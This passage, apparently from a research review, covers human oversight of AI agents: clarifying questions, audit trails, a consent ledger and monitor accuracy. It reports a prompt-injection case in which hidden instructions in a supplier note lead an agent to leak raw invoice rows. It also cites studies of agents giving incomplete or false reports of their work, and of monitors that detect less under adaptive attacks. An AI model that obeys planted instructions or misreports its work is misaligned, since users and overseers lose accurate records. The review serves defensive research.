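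An instruction to ask when unsure won't catch a mistake the agent hasn't noticed, such as treating the two Reids as one customer. More forceful instructions might produce more questions, but Morae's results suggest that many would be unnecessary. Claude Code's auto mode discourages clarifying questions, which avoids unnecessary ones but risks skipping some that are needed.

Fixed rules and the agent's judgement therefore work best together. The rule guarantees that the agent stops before sending the emails, whatever it believes, and the agent can ask the questions about customers that no general rule would include.

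### The burden of choosing

Every question takes time, and a product that asks too many will create a new form of approval fatigue. Participants in the Magentic-UI study already felt this after an hour. Six of the twelve thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, because nothing had been bought yet. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan when they had requested the change themselves. Choosing can also be harder than approving, since the user has to compare several outcomes instead of judging one.

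Designers can reduce the burden by grouping related questions. Two of Magentic-UI's participants said they would rather answer several questions in one interruption than have them spread over the job. Morae does this when a request lacks several details. For a flight, one form can ask for the date, ticket type and class, and show which defaults will apply if the user doesn't change them. If the bakery's list contained seven pairs of customers with a shared address, the agent could show all seven on one screen while it wrote the price email in the background.

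Grouping questions has limits, because some come up only after the work has started. The agent can't ask about the Reids before it has opened the list. If it saves its questions until the end, it may have based much of its work on guesses that the owner then rejects.

The agent can also rank questions by consequence and leave out the least important ones. The expected-value rule from the theory of approval gives a rough guide. Suppose a wrong merge costs the bakery £5 to sort out and each question takes 20p worth of the owner's time. If there is a one in ten chance that the agent would guess wrongly about the Reids, asking saves 50p on average and is worth the interruption. If two entries have the same name, phone number and address, the chance might be one in 200. Asking would then save only 2.5p on average, so the agent should merge them and keep a copy.

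Peng and colleagues propose something similar for Morae, which currently either pauses or continues. A later version could score how much each step needs the user and pause when the score passes a threshold. Payments would have a low threshold and scrolling a high one. The threshold could also vary between people. One participant was comfortable letting the agent work independently but thought others might want more pauses because they find monitoring it difficult.

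A ranking can be wrong if the estimates behind it are wrong. The agent might give the café's two entries a low score because their names and email addresses match, and merge them without asking. The owner would then lose a delivery address that she would have kept if asked. To limit such losses, the product could list the merges it made without asking next to the few it did ask about, and let her reverse any of them before the emails go out. She could skip the list on a busy day.

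## Experiments on records the user can check

The list of merges that the agent made without asking is a small audit trail. It is useful to the bakery owner only if it covers every merge and describes each one correctly. A fuller audit trail can also help her decide whether to allow the agent's next step, because the right decision often depends on what the agent did several steps earlier.

### What the record must hold

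Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

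To catch the problem, a reviewer needs five kinds of information.

| Information | In the invoice case | What she could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction, word for word | "Summary totals only" | The rule that the action would break |
| The exact action | Send `report.csv` to the auditor | A different file or an extra recipient |
| The effects so far | The agent has created a new file | Changes that the request doesn't mention |
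| Where each file or message came from | `report.csv` contains raw invoice rows | The difference between this file and a list of totals |
| Gaps, marked as gaps | "No record of how this file was made", if the recorder missed that step | The difference between a clean history and a missing one |

Hossain and colleagues want the description of the action to come from the software that will carry it out, because an agent's paraphrase could leave out a recipient. They also want the software to check again if the details change after the person has approved. Otherwise the agent could send a different file from the one the person approved.

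For business software, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a permanent log of every action and approval, comparisons of documents before and after each change, and a way to replay the whole session. These features cover actions and effects well, but someone reviewing the invoice request would still have to work out where the rows in `report.csv` came from.

A file's origin is difficult to record because a command that runs a script, such as `clean.py`, doesn't list the files it will change. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that compares the working folder before and after each command, so it can trace a new or altered file to the command that ran in between. This comparison can't show whether a command also sent a file to someone. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that instead reconstructs the links between steps from an ordinary time-ordered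 log. There is no agreed set of correct answers for testing such reconstructions, so a product that uses them should mark the links as inferred.

### The agent's own account

An agent usually finishes with a summary of its work, and many users read little else. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) took coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues had collected and compared these summaries with the log of tool calls, which the program around the agent records separately. A summary mentioned about one action in eleven. From the summary alone, a language model recovered roughly a fifth of the kinds of action in the log.

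Summaries are partly meant to leave things out, since a developer doesn't want to read about every file the agent opened. But they covered no less of the agent's work in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader couldn't have used low coverage as a warning sign. The summaries also came to resemble the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan. Such a summary would reassure a user who had approved the plan just when she had most reason to look further.

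The study doesn't establish how often the summaries were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported the agents' claims, and then checked 99 of the claims by hand. The model and the human coder agreed on only 55. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the coder found unsupported. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts. If a company used a second model to certify its agent's reports, that model could also accept unsupported claims.

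An agent's report can also be wrong because its own check gave a misleading result. For one test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), the researchers made a database fault return about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had tried writing to the database just before the fault returned, and the write had succeeded. The task was artificial, so the test doesn't indicate how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work. A separate recorder would have logged the same successful write, so the record also needs a later check of the result.

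*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that agents report what their checks established, for example that a program started "with a mock client" (a stand-in for the real one), instead of claiming the program works. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a draft specification for systems with several agents, would show other software's observations about an agent's health next to the agent's report and highlight any disagreement. For the bakery, a similar display might read "Agent: 400 emails sent. Mail service: 362 accepted."

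### Checking a finished answer

A complete record doesn't help users who can't find the important part. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI with its ordinary trace, before comparing flowcharts with other summaries. Mozannar and colleagues' usability results appear to come from the same sessions. Participants could step in or try again, and the table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

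| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate the saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent had asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several preferred to look at the final answer and investigate only if something seemed odd, but an estimated ticket price looks normal.

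The one failed pizza order shows the danger of relying on the agent's account. A participant had asked for garlic puffs and fries with the pizza. The trace showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later built their specification, the checklist of requirements and assumptions, into the trace. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and clicking an entry took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants from a large technology firm each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. The counts in this table follow from the averages the researchers report.

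| | Ordinary trace | Linked requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

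People caught no more wrong answers with the new interface. Accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two fewer right answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few participants the difference could be chance.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who had accepted a wrong answer were much less sure than people who had accepted a right one, and that doubt could have led them to check again. With the new interface, people who had accepted a wrong answer were slightly more sure than those who had accepted a right one. The increase in confidence after wrong answers only just exceeds what chance would explain, but it is plausible because the researchers based the display's ticks on the agent's trace. If the agent had wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. Many participants also checked the parts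 that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Live web pages might be better evidence than ticks. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a tool that picks out the pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. In the 96 agent runs they examined, about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. They tested the tool with 14 people at a university, half from outside computing and engineering. Participants also used a comparison display with the answer and ordinary links. Both versions included the agent's full list of steps.

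Participants who reached the correct answer took 130 seconds on average with the live pages and 168 with the links. They answered correctly 82% of the time with the live pages and 75% with the links, but this difference isn't reliable. Their confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with the live pages and 4.8 with the links. This study also found that a better display made people faster and more confident, but not clearly more accurate. Some participants checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, but not whether it had taken them correctly.

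The tool makes it easy to see when the agent answers without consulting a page. In one run, the agent named the bar nearest to a museum from its general knowledge, so the tool would have no evidence to display, which is a better warning to the user than a fluent explanation. But the tool missed about 14% of the relevant pages in testing, so a missing page could be the tool's own mistake.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement in accuracy. Its software, Trace2Flow, turns a finished job into a graph of steps that the user can open to see each step's inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of agents, 13 of whom had no recent experience building automated workflows, reviewed finished jobs with and without the graph. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

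As in Kim and colleagues' pilot, every job contained an error, so we can't calculate d′. The version without the graph showed little more than the result and a progress checklist, so the study is better evidence for giving people details of the work than for drawing those details as a graph.

The benefit also depended on the kind of error. When the request had sent two groups of news articles to the wrong destinations, five of six people noticed with the graph, compared with one of six without it. When the agent had accepted a job candidate from a fictional place as a European resident, three of six noticed with the graph and two of six without it. The graph showed that the agent had checked the candidate's location, but the user still had to question the place name.

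Accuracy also varied with how people used the evidence. Those who looked only at the output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the request and the output, did so in 17 of 23. Wu and colleagues didn't assign people to a way of checking, so careful participants may have been more likely both to compare sources and to judge correctly. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, assumed the job had worked, and missed an error. The bakery owner could make the same mistake by checking only that the cleaned list has about the right number of customers.

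### Asking questions of the record

People could also ask for the part of the record they need. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific research that saves every step, along with the code and data at that point. A separate "audit agent" has access to all of this. A scientist can ask it why the research agent ran an analysis or what supports a claim, or have it repeat the work.

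Queen and colleagues inserted errors into research reports and had people look for them. The proportion of findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high among people who could use an audit agent as among people who had only the paper and the code. The second group didn't have the full record, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having the record from the benefit of having help searching it.

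The bakery owner would probably find it more useful to type "Which customers did you delete, and why?" than to search a log full of file names. But another AI model would write the reply and could misread the record, so the reply should link to the entries it relies on. If it wrongly stated that the agent had deleted only exact duplicates, she could open the list of deleted customers and see the café on it.

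### A ledger for pending actions

Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger for cases like the invoice request, in which an action is harmful only because of what came before it. The ledger works in four steps:

1. A recorder captures every tool call with its exact details and effects. It never uses the agent's description of its own work, and the agent can't change it.
2. When the agent creates a file, the ledger notes everything that went into it, and everything that went into those inputs.
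3. Before an action with outside consequences, the ledger works out what the action would do, given this history, and compares the result with the user's instructions.
4. It classifies the action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if part of the history is missing.

The rule for tracing origins is deliberately cautious. If L(z) is the set of sources behind a file z, and the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

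L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits every source of every input, even if the agent used only part of that input, so copying or renaming a file can't hide where it came from. But a harmless file of totals would also have the raw invoices among its sources, since the agent has to add them up. To tell the totals from a copy of the invoices, the ledger must also take into account what the agent did with the rows.

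The reviewer's screen shows her original instruction, the file's history and the exact transfer, but not the ledger's verdict. A consequence statement directly above the buttons combines the pending action with the relevant history. For the invoice case, it begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that sending the attachment would pass it to the approved auditor. She can open the events behind the statement, and she has to decide for herself whether the transfer breaks her rule.

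### What the ledger changed

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. One group saw only a short description of the action, and another also saw its exact details. A third group saw all of this plus the user's instruction and a full log in time order. The last group used the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but connected the ones that mattered. The d′ values are calculated from the two approval rates.

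| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d′ | Median time per decision | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Reviewers seem to have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because d′ rises with each interface. They also became stricter, refusing more harmless requests at each step. The d′ values are rough, because each pools 240 decisions by 20 people, and chance alone could move it by about 0.4 in either direction.

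Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising that information, measured by comparing the ledger with the log, is much less certain. After adjusting for differences such as the length of the task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log. They also answered more questions about the situation correctly (82% against 77%), but that difference could be due to chance.

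Compared with a short description, the ledger doubled the time per decision and made the work considerably more demanding. If one request in a hundred were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the ledger would raise the chance of stopping the harmful one from 45% to 76%. It would also add about six wrong refusals and 28 minutes of reading per hundred requests. That could be worthwhile for payments or messages to customers, but not for every change to a file. Like Yan's participants, these reviewers saw harmful requests far more often than they would in ordinary use, so they may have been unusually alert.

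The ledger gave no advantage over the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short to explain a chain that passes through several files, and suggest a small diagram of the file's history. A plan graph of past steps might work well because the difficulty is in how the steps connect, but nobody has tested one for this purpose.

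### When the monitor is wrong

The volunteers always saw accurate consequence statements, but in a working product the monitor behind the ledger would have to find the consequences itself. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 points where an action would break the user's rules. It raised an alert at 107, returned "unknown" at six and missed seven. At 120 harmless points, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

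Under normal conditions, the monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. This fell to 60 when the researchers used attacks designed to adapt to the monitor, and to 51 when part of the event record was missing. The test cases were variations on only 24 scripted attacks, so the detection rates may not hold for other kinds of attack.

A ledger that misses a violation could be worse than no ledger. If the statement described `report.csv` as a file of totals, a reviewer might trust it and not open the history. Hossain and colleagues recommend an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries to see whether people catch them.

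The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked everything it classed as a violation or as unknown, the number of runs with harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless jobs. The monitor blocked more harmless actions when part of the record was missing, because it classed more of them as unknown. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. That person would see fewer prompts, but they would be the hardest ones to judge.

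### Finished answers and pending actions

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface barely changed accuracy, but unsafe approvals were less than half as common with Hossain and colleagues' ledger as with their simplest interface. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two teams asked people to make different judgements.

A person needs the true ticket prices to judge whether an aquarium calculation is correct. If the agent never found the youth price, the record won't contain it, however it is arranged. The person has to look it up, which may take as long as doing the task herself. Judging whether sending `report.csv` breaks the rule requires only the rule and the file's origin, and the ledger contains both. The bakery owner could likewise use a record to check that no wholesale customer was about to receive the retail prices. The record would help her much less in judging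 whether her new prices were competitive.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' ticks repeated the agent's claims, including false ones, while the ledger relied on a separate recorder and left the verdict to the reviewer. These differences may help explain why the ticks made people more confident when they were wrong, while ledger users' confidence matched their accuracy better than log users' did. But no experiment has varied only the source of the record or only the presence of a verdict.

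However, the two experiments' results are more similar than they first appear. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared their interface with a full trace, so the fairest comparison in Hossain and colleagues' experiment is between the ledger and the full log. In both comparisons, the improvement in decisions was small enough to be chance. Neither experiment shows that rearranging a complete record makes people much better reviewers. The evidence is stronger that people need to see the relevant facts, which many permission prompts don't include.

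### After the action

A record of an agent's actions can help the user undo the work, correct it or complain about it. Undoing it takes a saved copy as well as a description of what changed. Queen and colleagues used both when their audit agents found that the research agent had seen data reserved for the final test. They identified the round in which this had happened, restored an earlier version, closed the loophole and reran the affected research.

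Correcting one step without repeating the whole job is harder, because later steps may depend on that step. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted to go back to a mistake, change it and continue from there. Zhang and colleagues' tool allows this for web searches. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong town, the user can change the location on the reopened page and keep the other filters.

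Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, describe an agent, Pista, that recalculates later steps after a correction and keeps the original version for comparison. In an early test with eight people, five hesitated to make changes because they couldn't predict what else would change. After a further study with 16 people, Sabouri and colleagues concluded that reviewing finished work is not enough, because users who followed each step caught errors they would otherwise have missed. An early mistake in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed when the total looks plausible, so this finding is a good reason to check important steps as they happen. It is a weaker reason for simple jobs, which the user may have delegated to avoid watching them.

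When someone complains, the record needs to show who did what. Suppose a wholesale customer complains that the bakery quoted him the wrong price. The owner could use the audit trail to find the email he received, the price list the agent used and the step at which it chose that list. If the agent had ignored her instruction, she could show this to the company that sells the agent. None of these studies tested whether records help people in such disputes.

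A company could also use the record against her, because it would show she pressed "Yes" before the emails went out. Like a signature on a medical form, the click doesn't prove she understood what she was authorising. The record should therefore include the screen she saw when she approved. If the prompt read only "Send the price email?", she could not have known from it that wholesale customers would get the wrong prices.

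A record can limit the damage from a mistaken email, even though the email can't be unsent. With a list of the wholesale customers who received the wrong prices, the owner could send a correction to them alone instead of to all 400.
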